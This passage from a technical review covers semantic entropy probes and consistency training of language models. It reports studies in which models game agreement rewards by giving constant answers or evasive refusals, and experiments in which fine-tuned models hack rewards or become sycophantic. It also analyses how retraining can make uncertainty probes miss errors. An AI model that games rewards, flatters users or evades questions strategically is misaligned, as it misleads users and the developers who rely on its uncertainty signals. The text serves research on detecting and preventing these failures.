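For a Llama model, this raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy over four datasets from 0.747 to 0.834. It would also make the forced-answer test more informative, because wrong answers would scatter more, but it requires an answer key during training. In the same experiment, ordinary correctness training did not noticeably harm semantic entropy's AUROC, which reached 0.767, so such training risks a collapse onto one wrong answer but does not always cause it.

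Even without such training, the test can only establish whether the model has a settled answer, not whether it knows the right one. Its forced answers might agree because it says Rome whenever it has to name an Italian city, or because it repeats a misconception. A model that does know the subject might give different answers if the question has several right ones.

Researchers could compute a probe's training target from forced answers instead of ordinary ones. This would stop refusals from producing low-entropy labels, provided the model hasn't been trained to make its forced answers agree. The user would still receive the model's normal reply, and the probe would still read one hidden state per question.

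### Treating refusals as a separate class

In their biography experiments, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for very short answers because it otherwise hedged heavily. It also often refused to answer, so they set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". Under this rule, ten refusals containing these terms would score 2.30 instead of 0. But none of the ten Blue String Pudding refusals, as printed, contains any of them, and five refusals out of ten would not be enough to trigger the rule. The rule also treats every refusal as complete ignorance, which is wrong for strategic refusals.

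Reporting the share of refusals ($\rho$ in the earlier formula) separately from the entropy of the remaining answers ($H_a$) is cleaner. Five refusals and five answers of "Turin" would give $\rho = 0.5$ and $H_a = 0$. The entropy becomes unreliable when few definite answers remain, and forced answers could then supply more.

Studies differ on what counts as a refusal. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a language-model judge that is told to count expressions of high uncertainty and objections to the question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) does not count an answer with a disclaimer, or a list that settles on one item. Kim and colleagues count "I am not sure but maybe" followed by an answer as expressed uncertainty. "I'm not sure, but maybe Rome" could therefore fall into different classes in different studies. When computing entropy, it makes more sense to treat such an answer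 as definite, because the city is what varies across samples.

How refusals are scored also affects how well a detector appears to work. Ji and colleagues count refusals as harmless, but they report that the original work on semantic entropy probes counted them as hallucinations. If a probe gives a low warning score to a question the model always declines, that score is a success under Ji and colleagues' convention and a missed error under the original one. Kim and colleagues found that seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to expressed doubt, above both types of confident error. Unless researchers report refusals separately, a detector can appear to work well by flagging doubt that the reader can already see.

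A separate class for refusals also matters when developers train a model to abstain honestly. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) uses entropy to teach a model when to decline. If the training succeeds, the model gives matching refusals to questions it used to answer inconsistently, so their entropy would go from high to low.

### Scoring how specific an answer is

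Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, use entailment in one direction to relate vague answers to specific ones. Their method first forms the usual clusters, then finds the most specific ones, which no other cluster entails. Each of these receives its own probability plus that of every more general answer it entails. After rescaling the totals so that they add to one, the method computes their entropy $H_s$ and multiplies it by a penalty for contradictions:

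$$\mathrm{LGU}=(1+I)\,H_s$$

where $I$ is the share of pairs among the most specific answers that contradict each other. An earlier measure, in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024), also keeps track of the direction of entailment.

This removes some false alarms. Five answers of "1998" and five of "1 October 1998" have a semantic entropy of 0.69 but score zero here, because the full date entails the year. The method also detects more of the disagreement when some answers are vague. If five answers are "a city in Italy" and five each name a different city, each city receives a fifth of the probability. The entropy is 1.61, and because all the cities contradict each other, the final score is 3.22. In tests on eight models and four datasets, the method had the best average rank and improved AUROC over semantic entropy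 by up to 7.1%.

The method doesn't help when every answer is equally vague. Ten answers of "a city in Italy" form one cluster and score zero, as do ten identical lists such as "Rome, Milan or Naples". Five answers of "a city in Italy" and five of "Rome" also score zero, because the method counts the vague answers as support for Rome, even though they may reflect real doubt. A score for specificity would have to depend on how many possibilities each answer leaves open. For example, treating the list as a one-third chance of each city would give the ten identical lists an entropy of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. But a list doesn't show whether the model assigns its items equal probability, and "a city in Italy" has no obvious number of candidates.

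### Adding verbal uncertainty

Verbal uncertainty can identify refusals and explicit doubt that entropy misses, but models often don't express doubt unless asked. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, but hedging separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Even when a question left out essential context, the models stated an assumption or noted the gap in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted.

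The scores also depend on who interprets the words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that language models' readings of phrases of this kind diverge from the probabilities found in studies of people. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence expressed in a statement that the speaker could not confirm a date. Their ratings ranged from 25 to 45 out of 100. The instructions used by Ji and colleagues would give such a refusal zero. For "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", the ratings ranged from 45 to 65.

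Strategic hedging also changes verbal uncertainty more directly than any other quantity. A judge that reads only the words gives the same score to an honest "I don't know" and a trained evasion. It can identify the questions that need a forced answer, but it can't predict whether those answers will vary across samples.

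## What training a model to agree with itself does to the target

Researchers use semantic entropy to measure a model's uncertainty, but developers can also train a model to lower its semantic entropy by rewarding it when its answers agree with each other. This reward doesn't require the answer key or answer-checking software that reinforcement learning usually needs.

The simplest way to reward a model for agreeing with itself is by majority vote. For each training question, the software samples a group of answers from the model and treats the most common one as correct. Each sample that matches it gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

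Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, introduced a graded version called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization, or EMPO. It sorts the samples into semantic clusters and rewards each sample with its cluster's share of the total, so if six of ten samples fall in one cluster, each of the six gets a reward of 0.6. For maths problems, they drew seven samples per question and compared the final answers with simple text rules. For questions in other subjects, they drew 12 samples, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged whether two final answers were equivalent. The shares are the same $\hat p_k$ used to compute discrete semantic entropy, so EMPO acts directly on the quantity that an entropy probe learns to predict.

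### The pull towards the largest cluster

Suppose cluster $k$ has share $p_k$. A sample lands in it with probability $p_k$ and then earns $p_k$, so the average reward is

$$S=\sum_k p_k^2$$

which is also the chance that two sampled answers agree. Reinforcement learning compares each reward with this average. The difference, called the advantage, is $p_k-S$. It is positive for clusters that earn more than the average and negative for those that earn less. The largest cluster can never have a negative advantage, because $S$ is a weighted average of the shares and no average exceeds its largest member.

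Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out where this leads. In the simplest case, each training step multiplies a cluster's probability by $e^{\eta(p_k-S)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add to one. The ratio between two clusters then changes by

$$\frac{p_k}{p_j}\;\rightarrow\;\frac{p_k}{p_j}\,e^{\eta(p_k-p_j)}$$

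Every cluster gains on every smaller one, and the wider the gap, the faster it grows. With small steps, entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\sum_k p_k\,(p_k-S)\ln p_k$$

which is minus the covariance between a cluster's share and the logarithm of its share. The two rise together, so entropy can only fall. It stays put only if all the clusters are the same size or a single cluster is left.

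Consider an invented question to which a model replies with a refusal 40% of the time, the wrong answer A 30% of the time, the correct answer B 20% of the time and one other wrong answer 10% of the time. The average reward is $0.16+0.09+0.04+0.01=0.30$. Refusals earn 0.40, A earns 0.30 and B only 0.20, so the correct answer earns less than average and training makes it rarer. With $\eta=1$, the rule gives:

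| Step | Refusal | A (wrong) | B (correct) | Other | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

By the tenth step, the model receives almost the full reward, its entropy is close to zero, and it has nearly stopped giving the correct answer, even though training hasn't changed the information it has about the question.

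A majority-vote reward pushes the model in the same direction. If ten responses match the starting shares, the four refusals get 1 point each and the other six responses get 0.

Real training uses small groups, and a group of ten might happen to contain three refusals and four copies of A. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied how much this sampling noise matters under majority voting. In one simulation with groups of eight and two answers that started with similar probabilities, the initially less likely answer won 30% of the runs. The outcome was settled long before either answer dominated. They also trained language models on multiple-choice questions and kept some sets of questions in training after an answer had reached a probability of 95%. None of the 1,792 questions that reached that point later switched to another answer. In the invented case,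 A could therefore win instead of the refusals if it happened to be overrepresented in the first few groups, and entropy would still fall towards zero.

### Why accuracy can rise first

Agreement training helps when the largest cluster is usually the right one. On questions where a semantically calibrated model has 70% confidence, a single sample is right only 49% to 58% of the time, as calculated earlier. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, single-sample accuracy rises to 70%. But agreement rises to 100%, so it no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

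Zhang and colleagues report large gains. The table gives accuracy in per cent for base models:

| Model and test | Untrained | Untrained, five examples in the prompt | EMPO | Reinforcement learning with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths tests | 30.7 | – | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
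| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

On the maths tests, EMPO did slightly better than training with an answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with mostly ten options per question, some of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The untrained 3B model scored below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so many of its replies must have failed to name an option in the required form. Five worked examples in the prompt raised its score as much as EMPO did. For the two larger models, EMPO beat the worked examples by 3.3 and 7.4 points, and those margins are probably a better estimate than the full gains of what the training added beyond the answer format.

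During the maths training, semantic entropy fell steadily while accuracy on the training questions rose. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of $k$ sampled answers was correct. The trained model did better for small $k$, but with tens or hundreds of samples the untrained model did as well and sometimes better. They conclude that EMPO mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. This fits the arithmetic above, in which training moves probability between existing answers and adds no new ones.

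The method also needs a model whose answers already agree to some extent. Llama 3 base models gave such inconsistent answers that training failed to converge, so the researchers used instruction-tuned versions instead. The average score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 20.8% to 26.3%, close to the 27.0% it reached when trained with an answer key.

### When it collapses

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) tested majority voting on several small Qwen and Llama models, with 1,024 training problems each. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had received extra pretraining on mathematics, improved and kept its gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its training reward rose. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

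At step 846, the Qwen2.5-3B model was answering 0 to unrelated science problems. One asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. For a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All the samples agreed, so each earned the full reward of 1.0, and the semantic entropy of the final answers was zero.

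The derivation for a single question doesn't predict this, because 0 was surely not the most common first answer to most of the problems. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so a change that makes 0 more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others. An answer that fits the format of every question has an advantage, since the model can earn the reward without predicting what its other samples will answer. Similarly, when Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, it ended up giving the same letter for most of them.

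The failures in the April study are more striking because of how Rahman and colleagues chose the problems. They used the answer key to keep only problems that a model solved in at least one and at most 15 of 16 attempts. This removed every problem that the model failed in all 16 attempts, which a developer without labels couldn't do.

A run's success depends on more than how often the vote is right. In a related experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On maths and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% of the answers replaced, while Llama models deteriorated once half were wrong. Those wrong answers stayed fixed throughout training, whereas the answer chosen by majority vote changes as the model changes and can drift to 0.

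Llama's reasoning stayed more varied than Qwen's, yet it learned less, although Rahman and colleagues had expected models with more varied outputs to do better. Improvement was better predicted by whether a model's written reasoning supported its final answer, as judged by another language model. To test this, they prepared Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before the majority-vote training. Fine-tuning on 43,500 maths problems with full reasoning led to real gains, which were largest when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help. Majority-vote training thus seems to work best on models that already reason soundly in the subject, although the evidence comes from models with a few billion parameters.

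Training a model to agree with itself can raise its average accuracy while removing correct answers from its samples. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by majority vote on 128 maths problems, selected so that the most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, one answer made up at least 95% of the samples on 66% to 79% of the problems where answers had not been nearly unanimous at the start. Single-sample accuracy rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, because the model had converged on a correct answer to many problems. But when they sampled 32 answers to each problem and had another model pick the best, accuracy was 60.3% with the untrained model and 52.6% with the trained one, because the correct answer no longer appeared in the samples for some problems.

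### Safeguards

To guard against collapse, EMPO trains only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between a lower and an upper limit. Above the upper limit, the samples are so scattered that the largest cluster means little, and below the lower limit, more training risks overconfidence.

With a lower limit of 0.5 nats, the invented question would drop out of training after the seventh step, when its entropy is 0.35. By then 92% of the replies are refusals and 2% are correct. The limit slows the final stage of the collapse but takes effect too late to change which answer becomes dominant, and it applies whether or not that answer is right. A question can also keep drifting after it drops out, because training on other questions changes the same weights. Questions that the model already answers the same way every time never enter training, so it neither reinforces nor corrects any consistent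 errors among them.

The quality of the clustering model also matters. For questions outside maths, Zhang and colleagues first grouped answers with a version of DeBERTa and saw frequent reward hacking, where the model being trained earned reward without solving the task. The problem went away when they switched to a clustering model trained to compare exam answers. They don't describe what the hacks looked like. A false merge spoils one label when researchers are only measuring entropy, but during training it rewards the kind of answer that was wrongly merged, so such answers become more common.

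Another approach rewards variety. Hwang and Hwang added a bonus of $-c\ln(n/G)$ for a sample whose answer appears $n$ times in a group of $G$. The required size of $c$ follows from a group that has almost collapsed, with $G-1$ copies of one answer and a single copy of another. The common answer leads by 1 point from the vote, and the rare one leads by $c\ln(G-1)$ from the bonus. The rare answer comes out ahead if

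$$c>\frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51. With $c=0.6$, fewer than 2% of the problems had collapsed after 200 steps. Many methods divide the advantages in each group by their standard deviation. But when the researchers added the same bonus after this division instead of before it, 62% to 77% of the problems collapsed.

The bonus kept correct answers among the samples but lost most of the gain in accuracy, leaving single-sample accuracy at 36.5%, hardly above its starting point. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model in which each question has its own parameters, that a bonus that treats all answers alike can never change their order. In the invented example, such a bonus can keep B among the samples, but moving B above the refusals takes outside information about which answers are right.

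### Constant answers, hedges and the required format

The shortcut that researchers have documented is giving the same answer to every question, such as 0 or a single letter. In none of these experiments did they report a model that learned to hedge by refusing or giving vague replies. The idea that a model would do so is an inference from the constant-answer cases and from the reward formula, which rewards agreement of any kind.

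It is a reasonable inference for open questions. A refusal, like the answer 0, fits almost any question, and some models already refuse so often that refusals form the largest cluster. EMPO would probably make Llama-3.1-8B always refuse many of the PopQA questions that it declined only some of the time. It is less certain whether the model would then also start refusing questions it can answer.

The required answer format helps determine which shortcut the model can take. All the EMPO prompts told the model to put its final answer in a marked box, and the software compared only the contents of the boxes. Rahman and colleagues used boxes too. In their maths experiment, Hwang and Hwang also gave a small penalty to any sample without a box. A plain "I don't know" gets no reward under such rules. In maths, the box should hold a number or a formula, and a number is the easiest thing to repeat.

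| Required answer | Easiest way to agree on every question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A number or formula in a box | The same number | Observed |
| A single letter | The same letter | Observed |
| Any text in a box | "Unknown" or a vague phrase in the box | Inferred |
| Free text | A refusal or a vague reply | Inferred |

A strict format prevents refusals but doesn't make the correct answer more likely to win. If refusals don't count in the invented example, the remaining replies are split 50% for A, 33% for B and 17% for the other answer. A now gets a reward of 0.50 against an average of 0.39, so training moves the model toward giving the wrong answer A every time, with entropy again at zero. The forced-answer test described earlier wouldn't detect the error either, because the model's definite answers would agree perfectly.

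Constant answers are easy to notice, because a developer who reads a few outputs will see 0 everywhere. Refusals on hard questions are harder to notice because they look like good behaviour. To tell whether the model had become more honest or just more evasive, a developer would have to take questions it used to answer correctly and compare how often it refused them before and after training.

### Other kinds of consistency training

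Developers also train for kinds of consistency other than agreement between samples. Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven such methods in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Five fine-tune a model on its own outputs after selecting or revising them, for example by keeping the most confident of three answers or asking the model to improve its first draft. The other two train the model to give the same response, or to process the question the same way internally, whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. None of the seven uses a majority vote or EMPO's reward.

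They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to behave badly in specific ways, then applied the consistency methods and measured whether the bad behaviour became more or less common. Reward hacking, such as writing code that only passes the known tests, fell in 63% of 175 runs. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly in general, fell in 72% of 160 runs. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, fell in only 25% of 174 runs and usually rose. Reliance on accidental patterns in restaurant reviews fell about as often as it rose.

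The two methods based on misleading cues had the largest effects. The one that matches internal processing lowered the rate of reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 19.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across conditions and weakens behaviour that doesn't. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, whereas the reward hacks varied widely. This resembles the pull towards the largest cluster, except that the cluster consists of similar behaviour instead of identical answers.

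In a control experiment, fine-tuning models on their own greedy answers, without selection, still reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs but barely changed sycophancy. Much of the improvement in reward hacking therefore seems to come from training on the model's own text, while the rise in sycophancy seems to need the selection or revision step. Sycophancy also rose mainly in base models. Among the Llama models, the rise averaged 20 points in base versions and about zero in instruction-tuned ones.

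The study didn't measure semantic entropy or hedging in its main experiments, and the researchers deliberately created the bad behaviour. If the explanation is right, though, training a model to agree with itself may well reinforce refusals, because they too follow a fixed pattern across questions.

### Ordinary preference training

Ordinary preference training can also make a model's answers more uniform, as a side effect of rewarding the answers that people or a scoring model prefer. A model could not earn a high reward in this training by answering 0 to everything. How much variety the model loses depends on which answers developers reward and how hard they train it.

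In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu measured the loss in March 2026 by drawing ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1.0% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the tuned version.

Other recipes had much smaller effects:

| Model | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% |
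| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned by its developer | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% |
| The same, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% |
| The same, after direct preference optimisation (Zephyr) | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% |
| The same, after the full Tulu 3 recipe | 0.5% |

The Tulu 3 recipe combines supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, yet the model's answers were almost as varied after this training as before it. Tuning evidently does not have to produce a high single-cluster rate.

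The 28.5% figure is rough because Liu grouped answers by how many pairs of neighbouring characters they shared, which measures wording more than meaning, and cut them off at 40 tokens. On the same questions, three entailment models put the tuned model's answers into a single cluster only 6% to 9% of the time. In a smaller test on 50 questions, the rate by character overlap fell from 32% to 8% when the limit was raised from 40 tokens to 200. Grouping by embeddings gave a rate of 79% on the full set of 790 questions. Liu doesn't report entailment clusters for the base model, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 1.0% and 28.5% is a loss of different meanings and how much is more uniform phrasing.

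The study's threshold check also contains an error. According to Liu, the single-cluster rate rose from 28% to 55% as the overlap required for a match rose from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement can only split clusters, so the rate should have fallen or stayed the same. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and compressed to 4-bit precision. Liu didn't filter out refusals, though the models rarely refused these questions.

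The token probabilities still contained some information about errors. On the single-cluster questions, where semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the average entropy of the next-token predictions in a single greedy answer reached 0.603. This signal is weak but needs no extra samples. It did better on grade-school maths, with an AUROC of up to 0.724, although flagging long answers reached 0.849 there.

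Liu's explanation is that preference training removes the variety between answers while leaving much of the uncertainty about individual tokens in place. Liu supports this with the Zephyr models, the only family where Liu tracked both token entropy and semantic entropy through each stage of training, but they don't show it clearly. Their token entropy fell by 34% across training, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, while their semantic entropy, computed from the character-overlap clusters, fell by only 13%, from 2.170 to 1.897.

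## What a probe can still show after consistency training

Consistency training removes disagreement from a model's samples, but the hidden states may still contain the information that used to predict it. What a probe can show afterwards depends on which version of the model supplied its training data. If the developer kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from before the training), there are three possible arrangements:

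| Probe | Hidden states in its training data | Entropy labels in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted | New model | New model |
| Frozen | Old model | Old model |
| Refitted with old labels | New model | Old model |

All three probes read the new model's hidden states. The probe refitted with new labels predicts only the disagreement that remains after consistency training. The frozen probe may still detect uncertainty if training left the direction it reads in place. The probe refitted with old labels does not depend on that direction, but it predicts how much the old model's answers would have disagreed, and the new model may get different questions wrong.

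### A perfect probe for a poor target

Suppose a model gets 360 of 1,000 questions wrong. Before consistency training, 300 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones belong to questions with high entropy. Afterwards the model's answers are the same, but only a tenth as many questions have high entropy. A probe that predicts entropy perfectly would perform like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
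| Wrong answers flagged | 300 | 30 |
| Right answers flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Share of errors found | 83% | 8% |
| Error rate among flagged answers | 75% | 75% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 10% | 34% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.53 |

For a yes-or-no warning, the AUROC is $(1+t-f)/2$, where $t$ is the share of wrong answers that the probe flags and $f$ is the share of right answers that it flags.

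Each warning is as reliable as before, but the absence of a warning is now almost no evidence that an answer is correct, since 36% of all answers are wrong. The usual label-free check wouldn't reveal this, because the refitted probe still matches the entropy of fresh samples perfectly. A developer might take the drop from 400 warnings to 40 as a sign that the model had improved.

### How a probe can beat its target

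In practice, probes predict semantic entropy imperfectly, which can be an advantage. A question's entropy depends only on the answers sampled for that question, while a probe gives similar scores to questions with similar hidden states.

Suppose the samples disagree on 80 of 100 questions about obscure composers and on 5 of 100 about capital cities. A probe that can only tell the two topics apart gives every composer question a score of 0.80 and every capital question 0.05, even when the samples are unanimous and the entropy is therefore zero. If 12 of the 20 unanimous answers about composers are wrong, and 2 of the 95 about capitals, the probe's AUROC on the unanimous questions is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for entropy.

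Phillips and colleagues suggest that this kind of smoothing partly explains their student's small lead over the sampled answers on TriviaQA. That lead depends on reducing the answer vectors to 16 dimensions. The student led for four of the seven models, most clearly for Llama 3.2 3B, with an AUROC of 0.737 against 0.666. They didn't test the explanation by scoring the unanimous questions separately. Ordinary entropy probes seldom beat their target. In the same study, the probe scored higher than sampled entropy in only one of 14 comparisons across seven models and two datasets.

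Smoothing also requires disagreement on neighbouring questions. Across models and student designs, students that reproduced the spread of the samples more closely tended to detect errors better (rank correlation 0.65), but a student has little to reproduce when the samples have almost no spread.

### When nearly all the labels are alike

After consistency training, the samples might disagree on only three of the composer questions and one of the capital questions. In principle, a probe could still rank the topics correctly. But a difference of two questions could easily be chance, and a probe with thousands of weights would have to learn the pattern from four examples of disagreement. If the samples never disagreed, the best fit would set every weight to zero and give all questions the same score.

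Clustering mistakes also account for a larger share of the high-entropy labels after consistency training. Suppose the software wrongly splits the answers to 2% of the low-entropy questions, enough to change their label to high. In the 1,000-question example, this adds 12 false labels to 400 real ones before training and 19 to 40 real ones afterwards, so the false share rises from 3% to 32%. The usual method of choosing the threshold doesn't help, because it divides any set of unequal entropies into two groups, however small the differences.

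The closest experimental evidence comes from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), which trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence in words. For each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. These targets required an answer key, and the study didn't train a probe on collapsed labels.

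The original plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low targets. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model stated near-maximum confidence about 98% of the time. When Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, the AUROC reached 0.774. Shuffling the same targets among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so varied targets help only if they belong to the right questions.

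Cacioli ran the successful version after the planned one failed, using one model and one random seed. Both versions lowered accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points. Missing information probably doesn't explain the failure, because linear probes trained with correctness labels on the original model's hidden states had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84.

Restoring variety without an answer key would be harder. Many of the low targets came from 729 questions on which none of the ten samples was right. If the ten wrong answers to one of these questions agreed, its entropy label would have been low.

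### Keeping the old probe

A frozen probe doesn't need new labels, but its inputs have changed. If training moves the hidden state for question $x$ by $\Delta(x)$, the probe's score before the final squeeze into the range from 0 to 1 changes by

$$\theta^\top\Delta(x)$$

so only movement along the probe's own direction matters. Suppose a doubtful question used to score 2 and an easy one −1, with a warning threshold of 0. If both scores fall by 3, the order is unchanged but the probe no longer flags either question. If only the doubtful question's score falls, by 3.5, it ends up below the easy one.

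Consistency training could well have this second, more damaging effect. When all the samples for a question agree, they get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Training therefore acts directly only on questions where the samples disagree, which an entropy probe should score highly. The model's answers to other questions change only because they depend on the same weights.

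Frozen probes have worked well after some other kinds of training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. He applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those they were trained on.

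If rotation by an angle $\alpha$ were the only change, and both groups of prompts formed round clouds of equal size, a frozen probe would keep a fraction $\cos\alpha$ of the separation between them, or 87% for 30 degrees. On the models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, Tsatsos's frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly fitted probes achieved. Their thresholds carried over less well. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the original models, and 38% to 68% on these successors. A developer could choose a new threshold without labels by deciding what share of questions to flag.

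Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found larger losses at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, which is the position that matters most for entropy probes. The probes distinguished AI-written from human-written German texts in six model families, and Laubrock moved them between base models and their post-trained versions. When the probes read the tokens of the text itself, the average loss in separation was at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth. At the last prompt token, it was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the layers. By the bell-curve formula used earlier, a fall in separation from 2 to 1 lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. The probes usually kept some of their ability, so Laubrock concludes that training reorganised the contents of this position instead of replacing them.

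The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. Tsatsos averaged the hidden states of the prompt's last eight tokens. No question or answer cue followed the request, so his probes mostly read the text being judged. Entropy probes usually read the final token before the answer, which is where Laubrock found the damage. A middle layer may be safer to probe than a late one, and in the newer models the best layers for predicting entropy were often near the middle.

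What a probe can still show also depends on the type of information it reads. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that the direction for truthfulness was very similar in base and post-trained models, while the direction for refusal differed and transferred poorly. The direction for doubt could follow either pattern, and may be more likely to change if consistency training also makes the model refuse more.

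None of these tests involved an entropy probe or a model trained to agree with itself, and no published experiment seems to have combined the two. Reinforcement learning alone is also largely untested. Tsatsos left out models trained this way because their hidden states had barely changed in a preliminary run, where their average cosine similarity to the base model was at least 0.9998. If majority-vote training changed hidden states that little, a frozen probe would give almost the same uncertainty scores as it did before training. But those models learned from correct answers, not from agreement, so this is only a possibility.

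A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could fit an entropy probe, train the model by majority vote, and compare the frozen probe with a refitted one on graded answers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar design for a truth probe, including a useful preliminary check that the probe works on held-out data from the original model. But entropy, unlike whether a request is harmful, depends on the model, and consistency training changes it. It would therefore be wrong to judge the frozen probe against the new model's samples, because a probe that no longer predicts the new entropy may still be doing what the developer wants.

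### Repairs and the labels they need

Developers can replace the collapsed target, supplement it with graded answers, or change the training so that it doesn't collapse. The repairs differ mainly in how many correctness labels they need:

| Repair | Correctness labels | Errors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy labels from an earlier checkpoint | None | Errors the old model repeated, and errors that training introduced |
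| A small graded set | A few hundred, renewed for new kinds of question | Errors unlike those in the set |
| A reward that ties agreement to correctness | A reference answer for every training question | Wrong answers the model still repeats |

**Earlier checkpoints.** Liu recommends sampling from base models for methods like Semantic Self-Distillation, or adding token entropy to the target. Neither option needs an answer key. Refitting a probe with old labels requires the new hidden states to contain the relevant information, and Laubrock's results suggest some of it may be lost. In four of the six families, even probes fitted on the post-trained model did worse at the last prompt position than probes fitted on the base model, for at least one set of texts. A developer who can run both models can avoid this problem by using the old model with its own probe, but each question then has to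 be processed twice.

Old labels also become less accurate as the model's answers change. Suppose consistency training corrects 100 of the 300 high-entropy errors in the example but introduces errors on 50 questions that the old model always answered correctly. The new model makes 310 errors. The old entropy labels flag 200 of these, or 65%, and half of their 400 warnings are now false.

A better target would be the share of the old model's samples that agree with the new model's answer. That share is zero on the 50 questions with new errors, so the score could catch 250 of the 310 errors. The target also has theoretical support, because if the old model was semantically calibrated and the new model always gives the old model's most common answer, the old model's uncertainty is a good estimate of the new model's error rate, even though the new model no longer shows any uncertainty.

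Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested a related method that needs no sampling. They gave the post-trained model's answer to its base model and used the average probability that the base model assigned to the answer's tokens as the confidence score. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this gave a calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.173 for the model's own token probabilities and 0.244 for semantic entropy. On Natural Questions, the error fell from 0.453 with the model's own token probabilities to 0.246, a smaller relative improvement.

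Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the new model's final hidden states to the base model's, so the base model doesn't have to be run for each new question. On TriviaQA, this was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.039. Training the map requires no correctness labels, only both models' hidden states for the same text. A similar map at a probe's layer might let a developer reuse a frozen entropy probe, though Tan and colleagues used theirs only to recover token probabilities.

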